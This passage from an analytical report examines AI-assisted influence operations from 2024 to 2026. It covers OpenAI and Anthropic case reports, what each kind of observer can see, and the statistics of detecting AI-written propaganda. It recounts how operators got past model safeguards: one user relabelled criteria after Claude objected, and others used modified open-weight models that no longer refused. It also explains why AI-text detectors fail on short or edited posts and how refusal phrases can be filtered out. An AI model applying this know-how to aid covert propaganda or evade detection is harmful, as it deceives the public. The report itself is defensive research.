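Anthropic's September 2026 report supports the same conclusion about distribution. Its nine influence cases came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and the operators included governments, hired firms and an opposition movement in exile. Anthropic rated one case Category 1, three Category 2, three Category 3 and one Category 4, and left one unrated. Most of the content it found drew little or no response from real people. The material had the widest reach when state media carried it on FM and shortwave radio, satellite and global television. In several cases Anthropic closed the accounts before the operation had built an audience, so a low rating may partly reflect an early ban.

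Anthropic also seems to rate operations higher on the scale than OpenAI does. OpenAI described the Burke Institute's Category 3 rating as activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching authentic audiences. Anthropic gave the same rating to a Bangladeshi fake-news operation because matching videos appeared on many channels, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts. Anthropic also rated a UAE-directed operation 3 for running on several platforms. By OpenAI's description, both operations would be Category 2, and moving them down would leave five of Anthropic's eight rated cases in that category.

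Anthropic treats three Iranian accounts as one case. Their users worked in or for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which runs Iran's cultural attachés; a provincial office for Islamic propaganda, operating from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of a national propaganda body. They described their work as "soft war" or "cognitive warfare". Iran has no legal access to Claude, Anthropic's model, so they used VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they revealed who they were by repeatedly naming their employers, jobs and locations in conversation.

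Much of the work they requested was administrative. Claude wrote operating manuals, planned a portfolio of influence projects, designed personas and helped assemble databases of targets, including international officials and Iranian opposition figures. Anthropic judged that this would otherwise have taken a fully staffed programme office. The users also had Claude turn official intelligence bulletins into posts that seemed to come from foreign authors or ordinary citizens. One attaché-service user explained that their role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The posts were in six languages, with plans for 20. During the 2026 war, the users attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including Brookings and RAND.

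The Mashhad office also ran a content factory called Manjanegh ("catapult"), where dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. Paid campaigns spread this material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic gave its Category 3 rating because channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried the material on the messaging app Eitaa and elsewhere. Those channels may have had many readers, but they already supported the operators, so the fact that they shared the material is weak evidence that it persuaded any independent person to spread it.

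**The UAE-directed operation.** A single user kept a Claude persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a permanent instruction file gave it the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. Anthropic linked the work with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, whom the file listed as intended recipients.

Part of the operation was conventional. It paid for about 300 fake influencer accounts, and on June 4, 2026 accounts on X posted near-identical graphics blaming the Sudanese branch of the Brotherhood for instability in the region. Other parts targeted very few people. The user profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, compiled dossiers on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and set up a front organisation, which copied the identity of a real Swiss one, to publish human rights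 reports. Claude also wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with an instruction that neither speech mention the UAE.

It is unclear whether anyone delivered those speeches. Anthropic says in its summary of trends that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but says in its account of the case that it can't confirm the testimony reached its audience. If it did, the operation may have influenced a few diplomats without any post going viral, and the Breakout Scale could easily miss that influence.

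Reach is an even poorer measure of an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate that person's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. They also used about 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. This use of Claude is close to the one-to-one chatbot that Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, but that rating describes how far its public content spread, not whether the private conversations worked.

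### Elections in 2024 and 2026

STORM-2035 is a fair example of what investigators found in 2024. Its operators produced content about the US and UK elections, taking both political sides in the US, and hardly anyone shared it. In Taiwan and India, the people Daepp and colleagues interviewed had also seen fewer deepfakes in that year's elections than they had expected.

Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on their chambers' intelligence committees, attributed an online campaign against congressional candidates to Russia. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reported that the campaign used fake celebrity videos to turn voters against Democrats. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reported that it also used fabricated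 claims about candidates and posts impersonating real news organisations. Researchers told NPR that these tactics were familiar from earlier elections. The attribution comes from lawmakers of the party under attack, but intelligence agencies had briefed them, and independent researchers also pointed to Kremlin-backed groups.

Another case involved AI in both making and spreading a falsehood. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked the video to Russia and reported that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. This made the false story appear to come from a neutral source. Both companies have also exposed influence operations, Google through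 Mandiant and Microsoft in the STORM-2035 case.

Some operators may now be writing articles to influence what chatbots say. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reported on a coordinated network of fake local news sites covering races in 14 states. Researchers believed that its unidentified creators intended AI companies' web crawlers to collect the articles, so that chatbots would favour certain candidates. An analyst who counts only AI-generated content could miss such an operation, because a person could write every article and rely on chatbots to distribute the content.

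These accounts all date from before polling day. They are good evidence that operators tried to influence the midterms, but they can't show that anyone changed their vote.

### The cases side by side

A dash in the last column means that no rating is recorded here.

| Published | Reporter | Operation and apparent origin | Use of AI | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | Comments, articles, translation, code | None above 2 |
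| Aug. and Oct. 2024 | OpenAI | STORM-2035, Iran | Articles for five websites; comments | Low 2 |
| Oct. 2024 | OpenAI | Stop News, Russia | Political and commercial content | 3, partly on faked evidence |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Iranian accounts similar to STORM-2035 | Political content in several rewrites | Low 2 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Sneer Review, China | Posts, replies, an article, a performance review | – |
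| June 2025 | OpenAI | STORM-2035 again | Short comments | 1 |
| Oct. 2025 | OpenAI | Stop News again | Promotion of a news brand; adverts | – |
| Oct. 2025 | Fittarelli and colleagues | PRISONBREAK, most likely Israel | Content urging Iranians to revolt | – |
| Feb. 2026 | OpenAI | Rybar, Russia | Translation, posts, batches of comments | – |
| Feb. 2026 | OpenAI | "Cyber special operations", China | Editing status reports | – |
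| June 2026 | OpenAI | Data Center Bandwagon, China | Comments, images, code, work reports | 1, arguably 2 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Tech and Tariffs, China | Comments, cartoons, work reports | 1 |
| Aug. 2026 | OpenAI | Burke Institute, Russia | Promotional posts, replies, logos | Low 3 |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Political posts, Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Advertising agency, France | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
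| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Election platform for Malaysia, Turkey | Voter targeting, running fake accounts | 2 |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Exile movement, Iranian | Impersonation, profiling, videos | 2 |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Three state institutions, Iran | Manuals, personas, posts | 3 |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Fake news for rural viewers, Bangladesh | Headlines, stories, image prompts | 3 |
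| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, UAE | Testimony, reports, dossiers | 3 |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | Radio operation in the Central African Republic, Russia | Scripts, posts, staff management | 4 |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | State-media newsrooms, Russia | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | Unrated |
| Oct. 2026 | OpenAI | Dark Clark, Russia | Mostly internal reports; some fakes | 5 |
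| Oct. 2026 | OpenAI | Bogus Bylines, Iran | Articles, pitches, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Oct. 2026 | NPR | Midterm campaign, Russia | Manipulated celebrity videos | – |

These cases are strong evidence of which kinds of use exist. Operators have used AI at every stage from planning to reporting, and they include ministries, advertising firms and people working alone. By September 2026 investigators had also found both of the predicted uses missing from OpenAI's first list. The French agency's software rewrote news stories to suit different national and political audiences, and the exile movement used AI to hold personal conversations.

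The cases can't show what share of influence operations use AI. Calculating that share would also require data on operations that don't use it, and a model provider's files contain only operations that used its products. The companies also didn't choose the cases at random. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors as offering "a glimpse" of changing tactics, which reasonably describes the whole collection.

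Adding up the rows would also overcount operations, because one operation can fill several rows. STORM-2035 and Stop News each appear twice. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that the actor behind A2Z, an operation it had disrupted in 2024, also ran an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025. Combining the two companies' totals would therefore count that actor twice.

OpenAI's highest rating rose from 2 in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026, but the highest score in a growing list tends to rise even if operators aren't getting any better. Suppose that 5% of the operations a provider catches reach Category 4 or above, and that this share never changes. The chance of finding at least one among n cases is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 23% for the five operations in OpenAI's first report and 79% for the 30 it had exposed by October 2026. The Category 4 and Category 5 cases could therefore have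 appeared because operators improved, or only because OpenAI caught more operations.

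## Working out what each observer can see

The number of cases found depends on who was looking and from where. According to the detection explanation, AI use is common but mostly goes unseen. To test this, an analyst has to ask where an operator could use AI without anyone noticing.

Investigators may never find an operation, or they may find it without realising that a model wrote its posts. The second kind of failure probably distorted the early record. By August 2023 Mandiant, which studied operations from the outside, had found AI-generated faces in many of them but model-written text in none. Image generators of the time often left visible flaws in faces, whereas a competent comment looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Nine months later OpenAI, which could read its customers' requests, reported generated text in five operations. Operators may well have adopted language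 models in between, but the record would look the same if some had been generating text all along, because OpenAI could see requests that Mandiant could not and had started to publish what it found.

| Observer | Can see | Can't see | Reasons to publish or stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, drafts, plans and office work, often before anything appears | What happens to text after the user copies it; work done with other models | Publishing displays vigilance and helps other defenders, but reveals that propagandists find the product useful |
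| Platform | Accounts, logins, advert payments, coordination | Which model, if any, wrote a post; the text of encrypted messages | Publishing exposes operators, but reveals that they got in |
| Outside researchers and journalists | Public posts, websites, domain registrations | Requests to models, login records, most deleted posts | Publishing is their job, but money, data access and lawsuits limit it |
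| Governments | Intercepted messages, seized records, informants' reports | Much of what companies hold, unless the companies share it | Publishing warns the public, but can expose a source or look partisan |

### Model providers

Anthropic notes that an AI provider may see an operation while the operators are still choosing their targets, whereas a social media company usually sees it when its content is already circulating. Anthropic also concedes that it can no longer see an operation once the content is published, and then has to rely on public research and other companies' data.

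In the Bangladeshi fake-news case, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program named fake_news_3.py, which generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented stories and 1,500 descriptions of images. Claude didn't make images, so the descriptions probably went to another company's model. Anthropic could count what Claude had written but couldn't identify all the channels that published the finished videos.

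Providers try to find where their models' text was posted by searching the internet for it. OpenAI traced comments from the Rybar-linked accounts to X and Telegram this way, though it couldn't establish how they got there. The method works only if operators publish roughly what the model gave them. An operation that OpenAI named Trolling Stone defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. One of its published articles was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, with the dashes removed. OpenAI might not have found the article if it had been edited more heavily.

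Farooq (2024), in *Content Warfare*, asked how OpenAI could be confident that the first five operations it reported had reached no substantial audience, when they had posted on X, Telegram, Facebook, Medium, Blogspot and other sites. The objection is sound for small audiences, since a post that OpenAI failed to link to an operation could have had some readers. A very popular post is harder to miss, because journalists and platform staff would probably notice it too, although they might not connect it with ChatGPT.

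Providers can also read operators' internal documents. The US broadcaster Michigan Public reported that, in the Sneer Review case, OpenAI found that the accounts' behaviour online closely matched the procedures described in the operators' performance review. Huo reports that Dark Clark's updates to superiors gave information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. Journalists had already covered the school event in Peru, but OpenAI could also report who claimed to have arranged it.

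OpenAI learned of an even larger operation when a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". OpenAI concluded from the reports that the operation involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It found matching posts online, but they didn't appear to come from its models, and the reports mentioned Chinese models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI would probably have seen none of this if the user had never opened ChatGPT.

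People who write status reports tend to exaggerate, and OpenAI could check only some of the claims. The user took credit for getting X to restrict the account of a critic, Hui Bo. X had restricted it, but OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the operators had sent the mass complaints they described. The case is good evidence that a large operation can run almost entirely outside a provider's view, but it is little evidence of how many do.

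### Platforms

A platform knows who opened an account, where they logged in and which accounts act together. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta acts on deceptive behaviour and coordination, not on the content of posts. It can therefore spot suspicious accounts before they have posted much. The company found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. Meta counts this as fraud, but an influence operation could use such accounts too. An outside researcher could learn little from them because they had hardly posted.

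A platform that can remove a network for its behaviour has little need to find out whether a model wrote the posts, and usually has no reliable way to do so. Meta and Google run both platforms and models, so each could in principle compare requests to its model with posts on its platform, but only when the operator uses both. On WhatsApp, which encrypts messages end to end, Meta can't read a message unless someone in the conversation reports it.

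### Outside researchers

The Stanford Internet Observatory was a leading university group in this field and helped produce the 2023 forecast with OpenAI and CSET. In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the eight-person team was breaking up. Its founding director had left, the contract of its research director, DiResta, had not been renewed, and the lab would do no more research on elections.

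Stanford University's *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)* denied that the university had dismantled the group under outside pressure. It said the founding grants would soon run out and that staff would continue some research on misinformation around the 2024 election. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024) called the collapse a victory for right-wing extremists and quoted a Washington Post report on two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries. The accounts differ on the cause and how much work would continue. Either way, a team that could follow a network across several platforms had lost its leaders.

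Researchers also lost access to data. In 2023 X ended the free access that academics had used to collect posts in bulk, and began charging tens of thousands of dollars a month for large-scale collection. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram in near real time. Researchers have to apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify.

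European law has restored some of this access. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request non-public data to study risks to the European Union. Platforms haven't always complied. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

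Even when platforms comply, researchers have to apply for data, which works better for studying a past election than for finding fake accounts that are active now. Someone investigating a campaign aimed only at Kenya or Bolivia may not qualify, because the law concerns risks in Europe.

Meta published its reports quarterly until May 2025 and now publishes them twice a year. In August 2025 it announced a new format and a gap until the next quarter, and its list of reports has nothing between May and December of that year. The titles can mislead anyone plotting cases over time. For example, the August 2026 report has "second half" in its title but mainly covers Meta's work in the first half of the year.

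### Governments

Intelligence agencies can intercept operators' messages and recruit informants, but a detailed public accusation may show an adversary how the agency found out. Agencies sometimes publish their findings anyway. In July 2024, as Farooq notes, Western agencies reported nearly a thousand covert Russia-affiliated accounts on X that used generative AI. France's VIGINUM regularly publishes technical reports.

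The United States has closed several offices that coordinated such warnings. Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapse in December 2024, and the department shut its smaller successor in April 2025. The attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere.

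After these decisions, the agencies could still intercept the same material, but fewer officials had the job of telling the public. US agencies jointly and publicly blamed Russia for particular fake videos within days of their appearance before the 2024 election, but before the 2026 midterms the public accusation came from two members of Congress instead.

In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt argues that AI companies can see activity that platforms and governments may not, and should report on it as routinely as social media companies do. She used to direct the Foreign Malign Influence Center, so she is well placed to judge what governments lack.

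Between 2024 and 2026, much of the ability to observe influence operations shifted to companies that sell AI models. Every operation these companies find among their customers uses AI, and they can't follow it once its content is published. As a result, the record now has more detail about how operators use AI, but independent evidence about who read what they published has become harder to gather.

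### Blind spots

Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines may still post in public. Investigators can then find the operation, but they usually can't prove that a model wrote the posts.

The public also learns nothing when a provider bans operators without publishing a report. And operators divide their work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the Russian operators, when they returned, also tried to use other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

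Providers may also fail to detect misuse of their own products. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* noted in May 2024 that a Russian fake-news operation run by an American had reportedly used OpenAI's tools. That operation was not among the five OpenAI had just disclosed.

Private messages leave even less evidence for outsiders to find. The Iranian exile movement's operators sent a fake breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts of the activist they were impersonating, all at once. Anthropic could tell that AI was involved only because the operators used Claude. If they had run a model on their own machines, probably nobody outside the group would have known.

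Language is a smaller obstacle for providers than for outside investigators, because a model can screen requests in Bengali or Persian, while outsiders need people who read the language. In August 2023, fake obituaries of a living Chinese dissident, Jie Lijian, spread online. Voice of America's Chinese service reported on them that October. OpenAI did not report until February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese police had claimed responsibility.

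These blind spots hide private or small-scale work much better than mass persuasion. An operation that wants a large audience has to publish where many people can see it, and some of them may investigate. Missed detection is therefore a plausible reason why so few operators appear in the record, but a much less convincing reason why the known operations reached so few people, since investigators have already found those operations and looked for their audiences.

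### How cases come to light

Observers sometimes find cases through tips from others. Of Anthropic's nine influence cases, two began with tips and seven with its own detection or investigations.

One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. It had reported that the Wagner Group created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic, and it independently confirmed who was involved in the operation. Anthropic then found a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, who had Claude write staff contracts demanding loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user also had it score employees' articles and recommend whom to fire. The researchers knew about the station and the people around it, but only Anthropic could read the user's requests to Claude.

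The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform. Meta gave OpenAI a similar tip in a case that OpenAI named No Bell. OpenAI found a user, probably in Russia, writing articles that praised Russia's role in Africa. Many of them appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database.

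Three companies could each see part of No Bell. Facebook's records showed that people in Russia and Ukraine ran some of the pages that posed as African news outlets. OpenAI could read Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager. The user also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini, Google's model, so Google may have held records of the pictures.

OpenAI also shared what it knew about the Burke Institute with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to Brandt, Meta reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites, a detail that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's account.

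Because of these exchanges, losing one observer harms the others. If All Eyes on Wagner had closed, Anthropic might have found the radio operation later or not at all. Tips also direct attention towards operators whom somebody already suspects, so a newcomer is more likely to escape notice. And two companies' lists of cases aren't independent samples if one company helped compile the other's, which complicates any statistical estimate of the cases that everyone missed.

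Observers sometimes identify the same accounts independently. OpenAI noted that X appeared to have suspended a group of accounts linked to the Tech and Tariffs campaign independently of OpenAI's assessment. Such agreement is more informative than a case that one company passed to another, because neither company started looking because of the other's suspicions.

### What companies gain from publishing

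Anthropic says it publishes its reports because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. The reports also advertise its vigilance, and OpenAI's reports serve its political aims as well. For example, OpenAI began its June 2026 report on the Chinese campaigns against data centres and the company itself by stating its mission to build "democratic AI".

A company that sells a model would like readers to believe that misuse achieved little and that its safeguards worked. It can also gain from making its opponents look formidable, because catching them then seems more impressive. Platforms have similar interests. Meta argues that platform defences still limit operations that use AI, which may be true, but Meta is assessing its own work. Outside researchers also have an interest in the threat seeming large, because funders are then more likely to pay them to study it.

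An analyst can weigh each claim by asking who else could check it. Anyone can look up the view counts on a public post, so a company that understated them would risk exposure. Only OpenAI can check its statement that the Chinese police-linked posts didn't appear to come from its models, so although the statement may be true, outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

Admissions that embarrass a company deserve more weight. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had objected to the political weighting in the radio station's staff scores, and that the user then relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would have left out the relabelling.

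Outsiders can check more when companies release details. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI named none of the outlets that had published Bogus Bylines' articles. Journalists identified some of them anyway, which let the Washington Post trace the Florida column. Anthropic published a sample of the French advertising agency's fake news sites and a technical identifier linking the whole network to one account. Goldstein, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, argued in a 2024 op-ed for this kind of data sharing because it lets outsiders confirm or refute a company's claims. Twitter once released large archives of posts from the state-backed networks it removed, which let researchers not involved in a takedown test the company's account of it.

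## Estimating how much use goes undetected

Every total in the public record is a minimum, because operators try to stay secret. Goldstein and colleagues noted in 2023 that lists of publicly reported operations probably leave many out. An analyst can estimate how many are missing by running a detector over a sample of posts, looking for operators' mistakes, comparing different observers' lists, or working out how much use can be ruled out when a search finds none. Each method depends on an assumption about cases that nobody saw, and a small error in that assumption can change the estimate several-fold.

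### Running a detector over posts

A text detector scores a passage for signs that a model wrote it and flags anything above a threshold. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 posts, 100 are AI-made. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 90 AI-made posts and 198 human ones, so only 31% of its 288 flags would be right. An analyst who reported the flagged share, 2.9%, as the share of AI-made posts would overstate the true figure of 1% nearly threefold.

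An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made posts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human posts that it leaves alone. The corrected estimate is

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which gives the correct answer, 1%. If the detector actually flags 3% of human posts but the analyst believes the rate is 2%, it flags 387 posts and the formula gives about 2%, twice the true figure. With the same mistake, a sample containing no AI-made posts would yield an estimate of about 1%.

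Some detectors have very low false-alarm rates on long text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release, and both rarely flagged one as AI-written. GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and also counted essays that it labelled "mixed". This increase matters for detecting influence operations because their staff often use a model to polish or translate a human draft, and a detector may label the result "mixed".

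Social media posts are much shorter than essays. Many detectors average a score over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage. An average over a few tokens is more erratic, so more human passages cross the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the size of this effect. If a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human passages that are n₀ tokens long, then at length n it wrongly flags

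1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)).

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the area to its right, and Φ gives the share to the left of any point. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate at 200 tokens would therefore have a rate of about 12% at 50 tokens.

The formula holds only if the average score of human text is the same at every length. That was true of Binoculars, a widely used detector. With a threshold set at 200 tokens for a 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged 29% of human passages that were 10 tokens long. Another detector's average score shifted with length, and its false-alarm rate fell to 1%, but it missed more AI text. Janga and Zhan could bring the average rate back to 5% by setting a separate threshold for each length. Even then, Binoculars detected only 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens.

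Janga and Zhan used encyclopedia entries, news and product reviews. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) instead compared real social media posts about nine disasters with posts that a small open-weight model had written from the same facts. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones, which is barely better than guessing. Retraining part of it on disaster posts seemed to help a great deal, but a simple program could separate original human posts from AI ones about as well using only seven surface features (such as hashtags, links and length), most of which an operator could change in seconds.

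These results matter because the correction formula divides by the difference between the share of AI posts flagged and the share of human posts flagged. The smaller that difference, the more an error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate.

| Detector and text | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Rise in the estimate if the false-alarm rate is one point higher than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
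| Invented example | 90% | 2% | About 1 point |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens (Janga and Zhan) | 59.1% | 6.8% | About 2 points |
| Binoculars, 10 tokens (Janga and Zhan) | 10.5% | 5.9% | About 22 points |
| OSM-Det, disaster posts (Zhou and Zhan) | 39.0% | 37.8% | About 80 points |

*The last column assumes that few of the posts are AI-made.*

Detectors do better when they can judge an account by many posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on the results. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random AI post as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best detector reached 0.97 on posts like those it had trained on, but none did better than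 0.72 on single tweets from fox8, a real network of automated accounts from 2023. Averaging the scores of each account's tweets raised the best result to 0.99, and about 20 tweets per account were enough for 0.97.

That is promising, since many operations run accounts that post often. But fox8 was easy to detect, because its accounts had given themselves away and used an early version of ChatGPT. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that text from a larger model was harder to detect. Even with a good AUC, an analyst doesn't know the false-alarm rate, which the correction formula requires.

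The rate of false alarms also depends on who is writing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test in which seven older detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Propaganda staff who write in a foreign language might trigger the same error, so a detector could indicate heavy AI use in an operation where people wrote everything.

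The best safeguard is to measure how often a detector wrongly flags similar text written before capable models existed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did this for websites, using 30 archived crawls of the web from 2019 to 2021 and counting every flag as a mistake. For propaganda, an analyst could use the pre-2020 posts in the archives Twitter released of state-backed accounts.

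Researchers who counted bots on Twitter had a similar problem. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) estimated that 9% to 15% of accounts were bots, depending on which examples were used to train the detector. Later studies often relied on a tool called Botometer. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that such studies had counted as bots and found no social bots. People can also miss a well-disguised bot, so this doesn't prove that there were none, but it does show that a body of research can be built on a detector's mistakes.

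### Slips that give operators away

Operators sometimes publish proof of AI use by accident. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people who were innocently sharing ChatGPT's output.

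Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer followed those links to 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the sites. The accounts used stolen selfies, followed one another and replied to one another's posts. Among their recent tweets, 1,205 revealed that a model had written them, and 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful. Yang and Menczer pointed out that the 81% doesn't describe the botnet's usual output, because harmful requests are more likely to produce refusals.

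Fox8 mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so it wasn't an influence operation, but it shows that someone was using ChatGPT to run fake accounts months before August 2023, when Mandiant reported that it had yet to see model-written text in an influence operation.

Yang and Menczer then tried to find more such accounts with OpenAI's text detector of the time. Its average score across an account's tweets separated fox8 from human accounts fairly well. But when they applied the threshold from that comparison to 1,986 random accounts, the detector labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They checked the 250 accounts with the highest scores by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Some of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

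In *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues looked for slips in a campaign that investigators had already exposed. They collected 2,646 French articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 websites that posed as news outlets. The sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, and its website network CopyCop. France's VIGINUM and Insikt Group, a threat-research team, had both reported on them in 2025.

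The researchers had a language model search each article for traces of the operators' instructions. It flagged 238 articles on 50 of the 84 sites:

- In 81 articles, the writer claimed an invented identity, often that of an expert with over 30 years of experience.
- In 115, the model commented on its own task, for example by noting that the original article hadn't mentioned President Macron.
- In 42, stray English appeared in the French text.

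One published article contained a ten-point checklist, generated by the model, of whether its output followed the instructions. The instructions included rewriting the source article in French, leaving out any mention of other media, condemning Macron and Ukraine's President Zelensky, and speaking well of Putin.

Icard and colleagues also found that nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of 2,385 articles from the French mainstream press. This is weaker evidence than the checklist, because human propagandists copy from one another too.

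Insikt Group had concluded that the operators ran versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model, on their own machines. To test this, Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles, on the theory that a model changes AI-written text less than human text. The results were consistent with Llama 3, but the effect was strongest for Mistral, another open-weight model, so the test can't establish which model the operators used. Still, the slips gave outsiders direct evidence of AI use in a campaign that model providers probably couldn't see.

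The counts are approximate because nobody checked the language model's findings against human judgments. Some of the stray English may not be a slip. For example, an invitation to get the latest posts by email could have come from the website's software.

VIGINUM and Insikt Group both judged that the campaign's articles were AI-generated. If all 2,646 were, searching for slips identified only 9% of the AI-generated articles but 60% of the sites that published them. This method is therefore much better for detecting whether a site uses AI than for counting AI-generated articles.

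Counting visible slips, such as refusal phrases left in posts, is a poor way to estimate how many operators use AI, because it reveals only the careless ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that slips expose 12 operators. The total would be 24 if half of all operators who use AI make a visible slip, but 240 if only one in 20 does. Nobody knows the real share, and it can't be estimated from CopyCop, because one campaign is little evidence of how careful other operators are. Slips are also easy to avoid. A simple filter can block any post that contains a known refusal phrase, and some of the Llama 3 versions that Insikt Group suspected CopyCop of using had been modified so that they no longer refused requests.

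### Comparing observers' lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning could apply to operations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one observer finds 20 operations and another finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The first observer has found 5 of the second's 15, or a third. If it has also found a third of all operations, there must be 60. In general, the estimate is the product of the two totals divided by the overlap:

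20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

Together the observers know of 30 different operations, so the estimate implies that they have missed another 30. With so few shared cases, chance can change the estimate a great deal. An overlap of 4 would give a total of 75 operations, and an overlap of 6 would give 50.

Governments have used more elaborate versions of this method on hidden populations. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) describes how the UK Home Office combined lists from the police, charities and other bodies, which together named 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery. The Home Office estimated the total for 2013 at between 10,000 and 13,000.

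The simple formula works only if appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. Companies that investigate influence operations break this condition whenever they share tips. If tips raised the overlap in the invented example from 5 to 10, the estimate would fall from 60 to 30, even though the actual number of operations hadn't changed.

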